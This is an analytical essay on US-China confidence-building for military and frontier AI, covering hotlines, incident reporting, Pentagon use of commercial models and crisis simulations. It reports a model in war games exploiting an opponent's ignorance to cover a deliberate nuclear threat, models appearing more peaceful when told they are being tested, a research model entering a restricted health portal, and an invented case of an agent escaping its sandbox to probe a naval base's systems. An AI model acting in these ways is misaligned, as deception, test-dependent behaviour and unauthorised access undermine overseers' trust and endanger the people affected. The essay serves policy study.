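Keeping the subjects apart prevented a dispute in one forum from delaying work in the other. UN discussions on autonomous weapons began in 2014. Kerstin Vignard, of the UN's disarmament research institute, told the CNAS panel that states had agreed to hold 25 days of talks in 2020 and 2021. By March 2021 they had held five. The pandemic caused most of the delay, but some states had also refused to attend a partly online session.

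The talks have moved slowly since then. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the convention's 128 parties could not agree in November 2026 on a mandate to negotiate a binding agreement. JURIST attributes the failure to American and Russian opposition in the headline of *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). If the UN had waited for an agreement on weapons before creating its scientific panel, the panel would probably still not exist.

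This argument has some force, but the panel was much easier to accept than a weapons treaty. Its forty experts write one summary report a year, which the resolution requires to be "non-prescriptive". The dialogue meets for at most two days a year. The task was modest and no state had to give up anything, which partly explains the quick agreement.

Because the lists developed separately, no single forum fully covers some uses of AI. Suppose an army uses a commercial model to summarise intelligence, the model invents a detail, and a commander moves troops because of it. The model is not a weapon, so the weapons convention does not cover it. The AI Act does not apply to the army's use, and the UN's scientific panel may not examine that use. States could discuss it under the UN resolution on military AI, but that resolution does not cover civilian AI, and the company trained and tested the model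 as a civilian product. No forum could easily trace the error from the company's tests to the commander's decision.

Vignard raised a related problem in 2021. If the states that want a ban on autonomous weapons took the talks outside the UN, the countries with the most advanced AI would probably stay away. She asked which questions would then go unaddressed, and what would fill the gap among those countries.

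Keeping the talks separate was a reasonable way to get them started, particularly while military and civilian systems were mostly different. The drawbacks grow as armed forces adopt the same models that companies sell to everyone else. A government could keep separate forums and still reduce these drawbacks by letting the forums share findings about models that both have reason to discuss.

### Which explanations fit best

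The lists' initial separation and their continued separation need different explanations. Timing and access to information together best explain the initial separation. CNAS wrote about narrow systems owned by governments, while the workshop wrote about general models owned by companies. The measures differ largely according to how general the systems were and who owned them.

Mandates are the best-supported explanation for why the lists have stayed separate, because the exclusions are written into the texts and some predate the first frontier list. Secrecy probably reinforced these exclusions, though the evidence for this is indirect. Differences in harm have the weakest support as an explanation, since each side has worried about most of the other's dangers from early on.

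The mandates restrict particular institutions, and none prevents Washington and Beijing from putting military and frontier measures into one bilateral agreement. Each government would still need information held by its companies to keep a promise about frontier models.

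## How military use of frontier models affects the division

Separate lists make most sense when armed forces and the public use different AI. In the United States they no longer do, because the Pentagon gives its staff versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. How much this matters for confidence-building depends on how soldiers and officials use the models, and there is much better public evidence about some uses than others.

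### What armed forces have confirmed

Office work is the best-documented use. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal that offers commercial models to troops, civilian staff and contractors. James Mazol, a senior research official, said in September that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million people had used it, about half a million of them nearly every day (Harper 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). Another official figure from the same week was higher (Graham 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). Officials have also used the portal to write reports to Congress, according to Hale (2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*).

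Heavy use does not mean the tools are powerful. One official complained of getting as much done in 20 minutes at home with Anthropic's model Claude as in four hours on government systems (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

The evidence that the military uses frontier models for planning comes mostly from an announcement. *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the version of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil handles sensitive but unclassified information. *US Department Of War Deploys ChatGPT Mil, Grok For Government On GenAI.mil* (Free Press Journal) lists planning, logistics, administration and mission operations as its purposes, but this list doesn't show that anyone has used it to plan an operation.

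Intelligence and targeting are harder to judge. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, has confirmed that frontier models also run on classified systems. These include the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff find targets. Michael told reporters that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Anthropic's models and found Grok faster than both. His remarks don't show which steps the models perform, which matters because summarising drone footage and ranking targets carry very different dangers.

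None of these officials described a frontier model taking part in a cyber operation. Shoker and colleagues included automated cyber capabilities in their 2024 list, but only as a task such models could take on.

Evidence about other armed forces is thinner. The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that Israel's military had sharply increased its use of Microsoft and OpenAI models after the Hamas attack of October 2023. In May 2025 Microsoft confirmed that it had supplied AI services, but said it had found no evidence that anyone had used them to target or harm people in Gaza. In October 2025 Reuters reported that about a dozen Chinese military tenders from that year mentioned models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. A tender shows what a military wants to buy, which may differ from what its units use.

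### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic allowed the Pentagon to use Claude, but its contract terms prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the dispute that followed, based on a court opinion. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts permit "any lawful use". In February, he gave Anthropic three days to accept that term, and the company refused. In March, he declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

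Anthropic argued that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. Hegseth argued that a model with too many built-in restrictions might shut down during an operation. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one of two parallel designations as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views. In September, however, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports.

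Without waiting for the outcome, the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work to other developers' models by September. Michael told Vincent and other reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake.

A developer's limits on use are one of the few things about military AI that a rival state can learn from public documents. This dispute suggests that a rival should not rely on them, because a ministry that dislikes a limit can change suppliers within months. While the September ruling stands, it also gives other American developers a reason not to insist on their own limits. The frontier list leaves several promises to companies, which can work when the promise is about what a model will refuse to tell the public, but a promise about what an army will do with the model needs the defence ministry as a party.

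### Language models in simulated crises

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, run invented countries during a series of crises. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises the results. All five models tended to escalate at first. They chose peaceful actions more often than escalatory ones, but most occasionally chose violent or even nuclear attacks.

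Those models are now obsolete, but three studies have tested later ones. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026) is the closest successor to Rivera's experiment. In its game, models again led invented countries over many turns. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026), from CSIS and the company Scale AI, used single multiple-choice questions instead of a game. The third study is *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, September 2026).

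| Study | What the models did | Models | Number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | Played the leaders of rival nuclear powers | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash | 21 games with 329 turns in total |
| Jensen and colleagues | Chose from fixed options in nuclear-policy scenarios | Eight American and Chinese models | 9,514 prompts, five times per model |
| Chupilkin | Rated their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100 | Twenty models from 13 developers | 32 scenarios, ten times per model with and without an added sentence |

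In Payne's games, each model assessed the situation on every turn, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. A model chose it once, and the other two cases came from a rule that imitated accidents by sometimes replacing a move with a more extreme one. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so time pressure may not explain the whole difference.

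Under the accident rule, only the player whose move had gone wrong knew that it was an accident. In several games, Claude reasoned that the opponent's ignorance gave it cover for a deliberate nuclear threat. A hotline helps after an accident only if the side that caused it wants to explain, and a leader who sees an advantage in the confusion may prefer to say nothing.

Jensen and colleagues gave models 151 scenarios involving real countries, written by two specialists in international relations. About half concerned escalation and offered five options, from doing nothing to using nuclear weapons. The share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Every model chose to use them in less than 2% of its answers.

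That figure and Payne's 95% measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. A game lasts many turns, with many chances to cross the threshold, and Payne's games had winners and losers. Neither figure is an estimate of how likely a real war is.

The models' inconsistency may matter more to a headquarters. When the researchers asked the same escalation question five times, with the options shuffled, a model gave the same answer every time on only 43% of prompts. On 24%, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Averaged across models, they also chose a nuclear option 31% of the time when advising North Korea, compared with about 10% when advising the United States. This gap could reflect bias or real differences in doctrine.

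Chupilkin's experiment casts doubt on tests of this kind. Half of the prompts began with an extra sentence, "You are tested for alignment with human values". That sentence lowered the average willingness to start a war from 20.7 to 7.3, with a drop in all 20 models. It also changed the strongest influence on their answers, from the probability of success (in 17 models) to civilian casualties (in 12). A government that passes test results to a rival should therefore include the exact prompts, because a model may look more peaceful in a test than it is in use.

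### What a simulation can show about a headquarters

Simulations are good for comparing models under the same conditions and for finding faults such as inconsistency. An officer who asks a question only once cannot see that a second attempt might have produced the opposite advice.

But officers in a real headquarters have choices that these experiments leave out, such as waiting for another satellite pass, asking an ally, or sending a private message to the other side. Jensen and colleagues reran some prompts with "None of the above" as an extra option, and models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. The models' answers often proposed combining the listed options or attaching conditions. The study also has no human answers for comparison, so it cannot show whether experts would have been steadier or more cautious. A model that an army has set up with its own instructions and documents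 may also behave differently from the version researchers test.

The officers using a model matter as much as the model itself. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found the military group less prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. This is somewhat reassuring and suggests that training helps. Danger can also come from decisions higher up about how an organisation uses its machines, according to the same study. One official told Vincent that staff must run every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. The rule is meant to build skill, but it could also teach people to expect a machine's version of everything.

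The biggest gap is that the model chose or rated an action in all three experiments. In a headquarters, it is more likely to summarise information for somebody else to act on. A more useful experiment would give two groups of officers the same sensor reports, add a model's summary for one group, and compare their recommendations.

### A model that summarises sensor reports for nuclear advisers

Suppose a warning centre receives sixty reports in an hour from satellites, radars and ships. A general-purpose model condenses them into one page for the officers who advise on nuclear alert levels. Two of the reports describe the same radar contact, but the summary presents them as independent confirmation. It also omits a note that the radar has been faulty since morning. The officers recommend a higher alert, their leaders agree, and bombers disperse to other airfields. A rival sees the bombers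 move and raises its own alert.

The state has kept its pledge of human control, because no machine came near a launch decision. Jensen and colleagues find that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made this pledge in some form. Broader wording would not necessarily help. The 2022 American nuclear review, which Horowitz quotes, promises a "human in the loop" even for actions that inform the president's decision. This case might also satisfy that promise, because humans read the summary before they gave their advice.

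The other measures on the military list are no better suited to military use of frontier models. The incidents agreement covers encounters with autonomous craft. Published test procedures would show how the military tests software in general. The Political Declaration calls for training and testing but lets each state decide what to publish.

On the frontier list, the model's public system card covers the uses its developer has in mind, and the developer may not know about a classified use. Incident sharing would help only if someone found the mistake and was free to report it. The rival could use a hotline to ask why the bombers had moved, but the officers would sincerely answer that they had seen signs of an attack.

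The measure that would have to change is the pledge of human control. It needs two additions:

- Before officers recommend a higher alert, someone must check the machine's summary against the original reports.
- Each nuclear-armed state tells the others whether it uses general-purpose models to prepare advice on alert levels or launch.

The first would reduce the chance of the mistake, whether or not the rival believed anyone was following the rule. The second would give the rival a better question to ask on the hotline, namely whether anyone had gone back to the original reports. It would also make an honest answer easier to believe. Shoker and colleagues argue that a state which has already disclosed a weakness is more credible when it later blames an incident on a malfunction. They also point to the US and Russian risk reduction centres as a possible channel for such notices, since Russia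 kept sharing information about missile launches with the United States through them during its invasion of Ukraine.

A rival could not verify either promise, and it might exploit the notice by feeding the sensors false signals designed to produce a misleading summary. A yes-or-no answer that names neither the model nor the network would limit that risk. Checking the reports takes time, so the rule suits changes of alert level better than a launch warning that leaves a president a few minutes to decide.

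Rewriting the system card would be a poor alternative, because the card is public and this use is a military secret.

### Present uses and future weapons

In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued that policymakers and developers were focusing on the wrong danger. They worried that a foundation model might help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, while armed forces were already adopting AI for intelligence, surveillance and targeting, where errors can kill civilians and escalate conflicts.

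Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker also warn that developers train commercial models on data that includes personal information, and that an adversary could use those models for surveillance and targeting. Military systems that rely on commercial models, they add, give attackers new ways in. Controls designed with weapons of mass destruction in mind, such as thresholds for computing power, address neither concern. They conclude that it may be necessary to keep military AI and personal data separate from commercial models altogether.

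The best reply is that an engineered pathogen could kill far more people than a faulty targeting system, and that safeguards have to be in place before anyone makes such a pathogen. A second, diplomatic argument is that Washington and Beijing both want to keep such weapons from criminals and terrorists, but they have most to hide about intelligence and targeting, because they spy on each other and plan against each other's forces.

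This reply justifies continued work on weapons of mass destruction, but it does not justify leaving out present military use. The danger in the nuclear-advice example is one that neither government wants, and it arises from the kind of intelligence work that Khlaaf and colleagues describe. Their central factual claim has also become harder to dispute since 2024, because American officials now openly discuss frontier models in Maven.

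Their remedy looks less realistic. Harper quotes Mazol saying that only about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI when it relied mainly on "homebrew, bespoke models". An army that has become used to commercial models will not readily go back to bespoke ones. Negotiators would probably achieve more by asking armed forces to disclose broad categories of use than by asking them to give up commercial models.

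### Narrow systems

None of this applies to a missile-defence system that tracks incoming warheads, or to software that keeps a drone on course when it loses its satellite signal. Each does one task, and the military that owns it can test it on that task. A developer's tests for knowledge of pathogens don't measure whether an interceptor will hit its target.

The information worth sharing also differs. A neighbouring state needs to know how a patrol drone will behave when another aircraft approaches, and the military list's rules for encounters already cover this. Detailed test results for missile defence could show an attacker how to get past it, so a joint list that required evaluations of every system would give governments a good reason to reject all of it.

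Narrow systems will remain in use for now. At the conference Harper covered, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that computing capacity was running short and that the department needed models of the right size for each task. That could favour small specialised models over general ones.

The military list alone is therefore still adequate for many weapons. Problems arise when someone adds a general-purpose model to a narrow system, for example to explain a missile-defence display to its crew, because the explanation can be wrong even when the tracking software works perfectly. For each system, negotiators could ask whether people act on information or advice from a general-purpose model. If so, negotiators need facts from the developer as well as from the armed forces. If not, a frontier measure would add little except paperwork.

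## Joining hotlines and incident reports

The two lists match most closely on hotlines, so these should be the easiest part to merge. Whether to merge them is now a practical question, because the United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to sign a separate memorandum on military crises.

### The autonomous incidents agreement

CNAS models its proposal on the 1972 naval accord and the much older maritime prize law. For centuries, warships and privateers acted largely on their own at sea, much as a drone does when it loses its radio link. European states therefore agreed in advance which ships these vessels could attack, what markings they had to carry and how they had to treat captured crews.

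The agreement would set rules for how autonomous craft behave when they meet other forces, mainly at sea and in the air. States would also give notice when they might send such craft into a disputed area, and their militaries would consult when questions arose. A hotline could handle urgent questions. The agreement would not have to be legally binding, but CNAS thinks the parties would need to put it in writing so that everyone knew what to expect.

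Its main attraction is that outsiders can watch how a drone behaves even though they cannot read its code. How much they can check depends on the wording of the rules. A radar log can show whether a drone stayed 500 metres from crewed ships, but not whether it "behaved responsibly".

However, past good behaviour is weaker evidence for a drone than for a crew. A captain who has kept clear of other ships for years probably has settled habits, but a navy can change how a drone behaves overnight by loading new software. Advance notice and the right to ask questions are therefore useful even when it is easy to see whether the rules are being followed.

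CNAS would prefer rules that a state harms itself by breaking. An army that kills prisoners, for example, gives its enemies a reason to fight to the death. For drones, CNAS suggests a "shoot-second posture", in which autonomous craft fire only if someone fires on them first. If every state followed that rule, and the software could tell an attack from a stray shot or a warning flare, no drone would start a fight.

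There is little direct evidence on whether states would accept such an agreement. Shoker and colleagues cited the idea in 2023 but did not examine whether navies would agree to the rules. CNAS notes that American and Chinese forces continued to have incidents after the two countries signed the 1998 maritime agreement and a 2014 memorandum on air and sea encounters. It is somewhat encouraged by a February 2020 article in which Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in China's army, recommended confidence-building measures that would include military AI and cited the 1972 accord as an example.

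One officer's article is weak evidence that the new rules are feasible. A stronger argument is that they could be added to the existing maritime talks, which resumed in 2024, though this would also bring in the dispute about where foreign forces may operate. A rule on how far a drone boat must stay from a warship looks achievable, but advance notice of drones in the South China Sea would be much harder to agree on, because giving notice could look like asking permission.

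### Reporting failures of frontier models

The workshop's hotlines would help states establish who or what caused an escalation and let them explain their red lines before anyone crossed them. Shoker and colleagues add that with three major military powers, one might exploit the crisis messages of the other two, a complication Washington and Moscow did not face in 1963.

Incident sharing is slower than a hotline and has a different purpose. Airlines, hospitals and cybersecurity firms report accidents and near misses so that others can avoid them. The proceedings give a naval example of a fault that such reports could reveal. In 2017 the destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with another ship after new touchscreen controls confused its crew, and ten sailors died. A report filed weeks later can't calm a crisis, but it can help an official recognise the same fault when it happens again.

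Public databases of AI incidents existed in 2023, but they contained mostly press reports. Participants proposed a similar database for incidents that affect international security, perhaps focusing on unusual vulnerabilities and unexpected abilities. It could begin with informal meetings between developers. A more ambitious version would include a response team like the computer emergency response teams that many countries maintain for cyberattacks.

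The participants had not settled on a definition of an incident, which might need to cover events as different as the discovery that a model can design a biochemical agent and a campaign that uses a model to spread disinformation. They also did not know why anyone would report an incident, since reporting would embarrass the reporter and mainly benefit everyone else. Protecting secrets would be harder than in other industries, because the United States and China would both have to trust any third party that handled the reports.

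An Australian case shows how badly incident reporting can go even between parties on friendly terms. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI research model entered a restricted portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI did not tell the agency responsible until 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI says the access happened during internal training and evaluation, and apologises for it and for how the company handled the response. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

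OpenAI's notice came 84 days after the access and went to the wrong kind of address. Gulf News' *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’* (2026) reports Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that OpenAI sent it to a public inbox. Emails and texts described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show that the government was then slow to act on it. OpenAI may not have known about the access for part of those 84 days, but a rival state that had found the intruder first would have had weeks to draw its own conclusions.

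### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September 2026. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), the proposal left out export controls on chips, the two countries' most bitter dispute over AI. Trump and Xi agreed to set up the channel at their Washington summit later that week.

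They did so in separate national statements. The White House announced a channel for "SI incidents" and the Chinese State Council one for "AI incidents" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. A negotiator should not assume that the two terms cover the same incidents, although the difference may be only branding. A patrol drone with faulty navigation software, for example, is plainly an AI incident, but few people would call it superintelligent. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out that the summit produced no formal AI agreement, so there is no signed text that could settle which incidents the channel covers.

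The military memorandum is a separate project. ABC News describes the one-page Chinese statement announcing it as light on details. Defence officials will presumably lead work on the memorandum, while Bessent and He, both economic officials, lead the AI talks.

Little is known about how the AI channel will operate. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that either government could quickly alert the other to a serious incident involving its models (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026)). He also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel, what would trigger an alert or what should happen after one (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China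 AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)), and they gave no response time more specific than "swiftly".

The Shenzhen talks of 18 and 19 November do not appear to have filled these gaps. The results officials described afterwards were unspecified "joint guardrails" and the reported understanding on humans in military decisions, and neither establishes when a duty officer should use a hotline.

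The phrase "its models" in Bessent's description is clear enough when an American company runs its own model in its own data centre, but much less clear when criminals in a third country run a Chinese model that anyone can download. In the second case, Washington might expect a warning that Beijing does not think it has to give, and could not give anyway.

### Choices for a joint channel

A joint channel would need a definition of an incident that covers both drones and models. The simplest definition would ignore the type of AI and look at the effect. An incident could be any action by an AI system that its operator did not authorise and that affects the other state's territory, forces or networks. This covers a drone that strays across a border and a model that enters a foreign power company's network. It leaves out a drone that sailors deliberately seize, because the seizure is clearly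 a human decision. It also leaves out deliberate criminal use of AI, which Bessent wants to include. Both governments could make such misuse a second category, covered in regular reports, because it seldom requires an answer within the hour.

The threshold for sending an alert is harder to set. If it is low, officials will receive so many trivial alerts that they stop reading them carefully, but if it is high, the first message may come in the middle of a crisis, between people who have never used the system. It would help to have two levels. An event that involves military networks, nuclear systems or essential services would require an immediate alert, and everything else could go into a monthly exchange, which would also keep the staff in practice. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University has similarly suggested classes of incident, along with named contact points and emergency procedures (Lim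 and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

The obvious model for staffing is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which the United States set up under a 1987 agreement with the Soviet Union. It operates day and night and sends notifications in a fixed format. Al-Sayed (2026) argues in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* that agreeing on what the format should include would itself be useful, because it would force governments to think through technical and organisational questions they might otherwise put off.

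The main weakness of this model, as Al-Sayed points out, is that the nuclear centres report what governments themselves do, whereas American AI companies share their models with the government mostly voluntarily. Some recent break-ins came to light only because the companies reported them. Al-Sayed therefore considers such a channel pointless unless governments also regulate the companies.

Without a duty to report, the channel would still have some use, since a government could pass on whatever its companies volunteer and answer a rival's questions. But such a duty would improve the channel more than any upgrade to the line itself. Companies should report to their own government, which can then alert the other one. If they wrote to a foreign ministry directly, it would not know whether the message had official backing. A company that fears a fine for every report will be tempted to wait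 until it is certain, so the law could penalise late reports more heavily than the escape itself. This might let careless developers off lightly, and Al-Sayed already worries that a channel between states will distract from corporate accountability.

Time limits should start when a company suspects an escape, because confirmation can take days. A reasonable set might be:

- two hours for the company to tell its government
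- one hour for the government to send a first alert, even if it is incomplete
- thirty minutes for the other side to acknowledge it
- an update every four hours until both sides agree that the event is over

These numbers are only a starting point. Experts cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* warn that the two governments might have only minutes to prevent a nuclear crisis. No reporting system can help much in that time, so the experts also propose keeping nuclear systems off-limits altogether.

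The first account of an incident will often be wrong, so the two governments could exchange a fuller report after thirty days and review all incidents once a year, as the American and Soviet navies did.

### An escaped agent, hour by hour

In this invented case, an American company is testing how well an AI agent can find flaws in software. The test is supposed to run on a sealed network, but someone has misconfigured a server and the agent gets out.

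| Hours since escape | In the United States | In China |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody notices. | The agent enters the network of a power company in a port city. The same network serves a naval base. |
| 3 | Still nobody notices. | Engineers see an intruder probing the controls for the base's electricity. They call the military. |
| 5 | Intelligence analysts see unusual activity at the base and cannot explain it. | The base switches to its own generators and raises its alert. The intrusion is coming from American addresses. |
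| 6 | The company's monitoring software raises an alarm and engineers stop the agent. They do not yet know where it has been. | The intrusion ends. Officers wonder whether the attacker has finished preparing. |
| 8 | The Pentagon receives a question from the Chinese military about the intrusion. | The military waits for an answer. |
| 9 | The Pentagon checks its own units and truthfully denies responsibility. | Officers have proof that the traffic came from America, so they think the denial is a lie. |
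| 10 | The company traces the agent to China and tells the government's AI office. | The base prepares its ships to leave port. |
| 11 | The AI office sends an alert through the AI channel. | Civilian officials learn that an agent has entered a power company. They do not know about the base. |
| 15 | American analysts see the ships preparing to sail. | The civilian officials reach the military, which finally connects the alert with the intrusion. |

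Everyone here acted sensibly, and both lines worked. But the Pentagon's honest answer at hour 9 made matters worse, because it covered only the American military and the Chinese officers thought it covered the whole country.

Now suppose each country had one shared desk, with military and civilian officers in the same room. The American desk would receive Beijing's question at hour 8, check with the Pentagon, and call the main developers to ask whether any had lost control of an agent. The company's engineers, who had stopped such an agent two hours earlier, would say yes. By hour 9 Beijing would know that a company's test had probably gone wrong, and the message would reach someone who knew about the base, so the ships would probably stay in port.

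Beijing might still not believe it, since a spy agency that had been caught would also say its software had escaped. The company's logs would help, especially if they showed the agent breaking into networks in other countries in the same way. A record of earlier alerts about incidents that Beijing had not discovered itself would also help. But complete logs might reveal how the agent got in, exposing a weakness in the Chinese network that others could use. The desk could send the times and addresses first and leave the method for later talks between specialists.

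The same case would be more dangerous if the network carried orders for nuclear forces. Al-Sayed notes that the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review appears to leave room for a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks with strategic consequences, possibly including cyberattacks. An escaped Chinese agent's intrusion into such a network could therefore look like the start of a much more serious attack.

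### How channels fail

In February 2023 a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States, and the US government concluded that it was spying. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call his Chinese counterpart. The line was working, but China's military declined the call.

Shoker and colleagues report several explanations from researchers. One is that China's military regards transparency as a disadvantage and thinks crisis measures normalize "increasingly brazen behavior." On this view, a hotline lets the United States fly and sail closer to China because it makes the consequences easier to manage. Another researcher pointed to incentives inside the Chinese system, where officers want above all to avoid blame for mistakes and nobody wants to bring the leaders bad news.

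These explanations call for different remedies. If duty officers fear blame, the channel's rules could require them to acknowledge every message and forward it within a fixed time, so that nobody could accuse them of choosing to pass on bad news. If China's leaders think that the line mainly serves American interests, no procedure will make them answer. They may see more benefit in a channel for AI incidents, because escaped agents and stray drones can embarrass either side, whereas the balloon was China's and most of the reconnaissance flights near China are American.

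Lim and Kok recall that US officials also could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Then, as in the balloon incident, one side was angry and the other wanted to explain. An AI incident could easily produce the same situation, so the first alert should go to a duty officer rather than a minister, whose refusal to take a call is itself a political message.

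A channel also fails when nobody thinks to use it. In the spring of 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report, which falsely indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts the episode, which CNN revealed in September. A hotline would have been of little use while the officers believed the report, because they would not have asked China to confirm the cargo. A check of the original evidence before anyone acted, like the one proposed earlier for nuclear advisers, would have helped.

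The channel itself can also carry false alarms. If the American desk sends ten alerts about escaped agents and nine prove false, the Chinese desk may be slow to respond to the eleventh. The sender could state its confidence in each message, and should formally withdraw any alert that proves wrong. The annual review could then compare the stated confidence levels with what happened.

The most damaging failure may be governments using reports to assign blame. Australia's prime minister publicly condemned OpenAI after it notified the country, which was understandable after such a delay, but other companies will have noticed. The temptation to assign blame is stronger between rivals. On 8 September, less than two weeks before Bessent proposed the channel, three US agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of copying American models in "malicious campaigns" and said the Chinese government was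 probably aware. China called the accusation groundless. A Chinese company that reported an escaped agent would have to expect a similar accusation.

The two governments could promise to keep reports confidential for a year and not to base sanctions on them. Neither could fully guarantee this, because reports leak and legislators ask questions. The promise would still be useful for minor incidents, where neither side has much to gain from a scandal. After a serious incident, the reporting government must expect the other to publish the report, and should accept public embarrassment as preferable to a military base being put on alert.

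### The case for keeping the lines apart

A shared desk would make the AI channel depend on military relations. When the maritime talks broke off in 2022, a joint channel might have gone silent too, even for incidents that did not involve the armed forces. With separate lines, a government that wants to show its anger can suspend one and leave the other open.

Because the leaders have agreed on a channel for AI incidents, their officials could also have it running before the militaries settle the wording of their memorandum. Leaving chip controls out of the proposal suggests that Bessent's team saw the advantage of a narrow agenda.

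Secrecy is another reason to keep the channels separate. Officers who discuss where drones will patrol don't want company lawyers present, and companies may hesitate to send details of an unreleased model to an office that includes military intelligence. Each government would suspect the other's desk of collecting information for the next attack. A message about a misbehaving chatbot could also cause alarm just because it arrived on a line usually used for news of warships.

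These are good reasons not to merge the lines, but keeping them separate leaves the problem in the example, where each line carried only half of the information. A forwarding rule would solve most of it. When an office receives a message that might concern the other line, it would send a short version to its sister office within thirty minutes, under the same reference number. In the example, the Chinese military's question would reach the American AI office by half past the eighth hour, and the developers would get their calls almost as early as with a shared desk. The Pentagon would also know not to issue a flat denial until someone had asked the companies.

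Most of this needs no agreement with the other side, because forwarding happens inside each government. Washington could require its Treasury and defence officials to start forwarding before the AI channel opens, and Beijing could do the same with its own offices. The two governments would need to negotiate only the common reference number and a common definition of an incident.

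## Joining military testing and model evaluation

Hotlines and incident reports are used after something has gone wrong, while testing comes earlier. Both lists include openness about testing. However, an army testing a drone and a company testing a chatbot start from different questions, so a result that satisfies one may be almost useless to the other. This complicates a merger that otherwise looks natural, since both want to avoid unpleasant surprises.

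### How a military tests a weapon

Test and evaluation starts from a job that someone has written down. For American autonomous weapons, the main rules are in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Suppose the US Navy wants an uncrewed boat that can find and attack enemy patrol craft in a set area of sea without asking an operator each time. Under the 2023 text, the main steps are:

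1. Before formal development starts, three senior officials review the design. They check, for example, that the boat will finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, and will otherwise stop or ask for instructions.
2. Engineers check the hardware and software against the requirements and repeatedly test their defences against hacking.
3. Testers run the boat in realistic conditions, against an opponent who adapts to it. They look for "unanticipated emergent behavior" and confirm that they can reprogram the boat quickly when new data arrives.
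4. Before the boat enters service, senior officials review it again, including its controls and the training of its operators.
5. Once it is in service, the Navy keeps collecting data and repeats tests when the software changes.

A system passes when its risk is judged acceptable. In the directive, minimising failure means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not to the lowest possible level. The Pentagon decides what is acceptable, and a neighbouring country whose fishing fleet works in the same waters might decide differently.

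The review by senior officials does not cover semi-autonomous weapons, or supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden attack, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the waivers and the ambiguity of key terms. The semi-autonomous category is broad enough to include weapons whose software finds and ranks targets, as long as an operator makes the final choice. A weapon could therefore use a language model to rank targets without going through senior review, though the ordinary testing rules would still apply.

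### How developers look for unknown abilities

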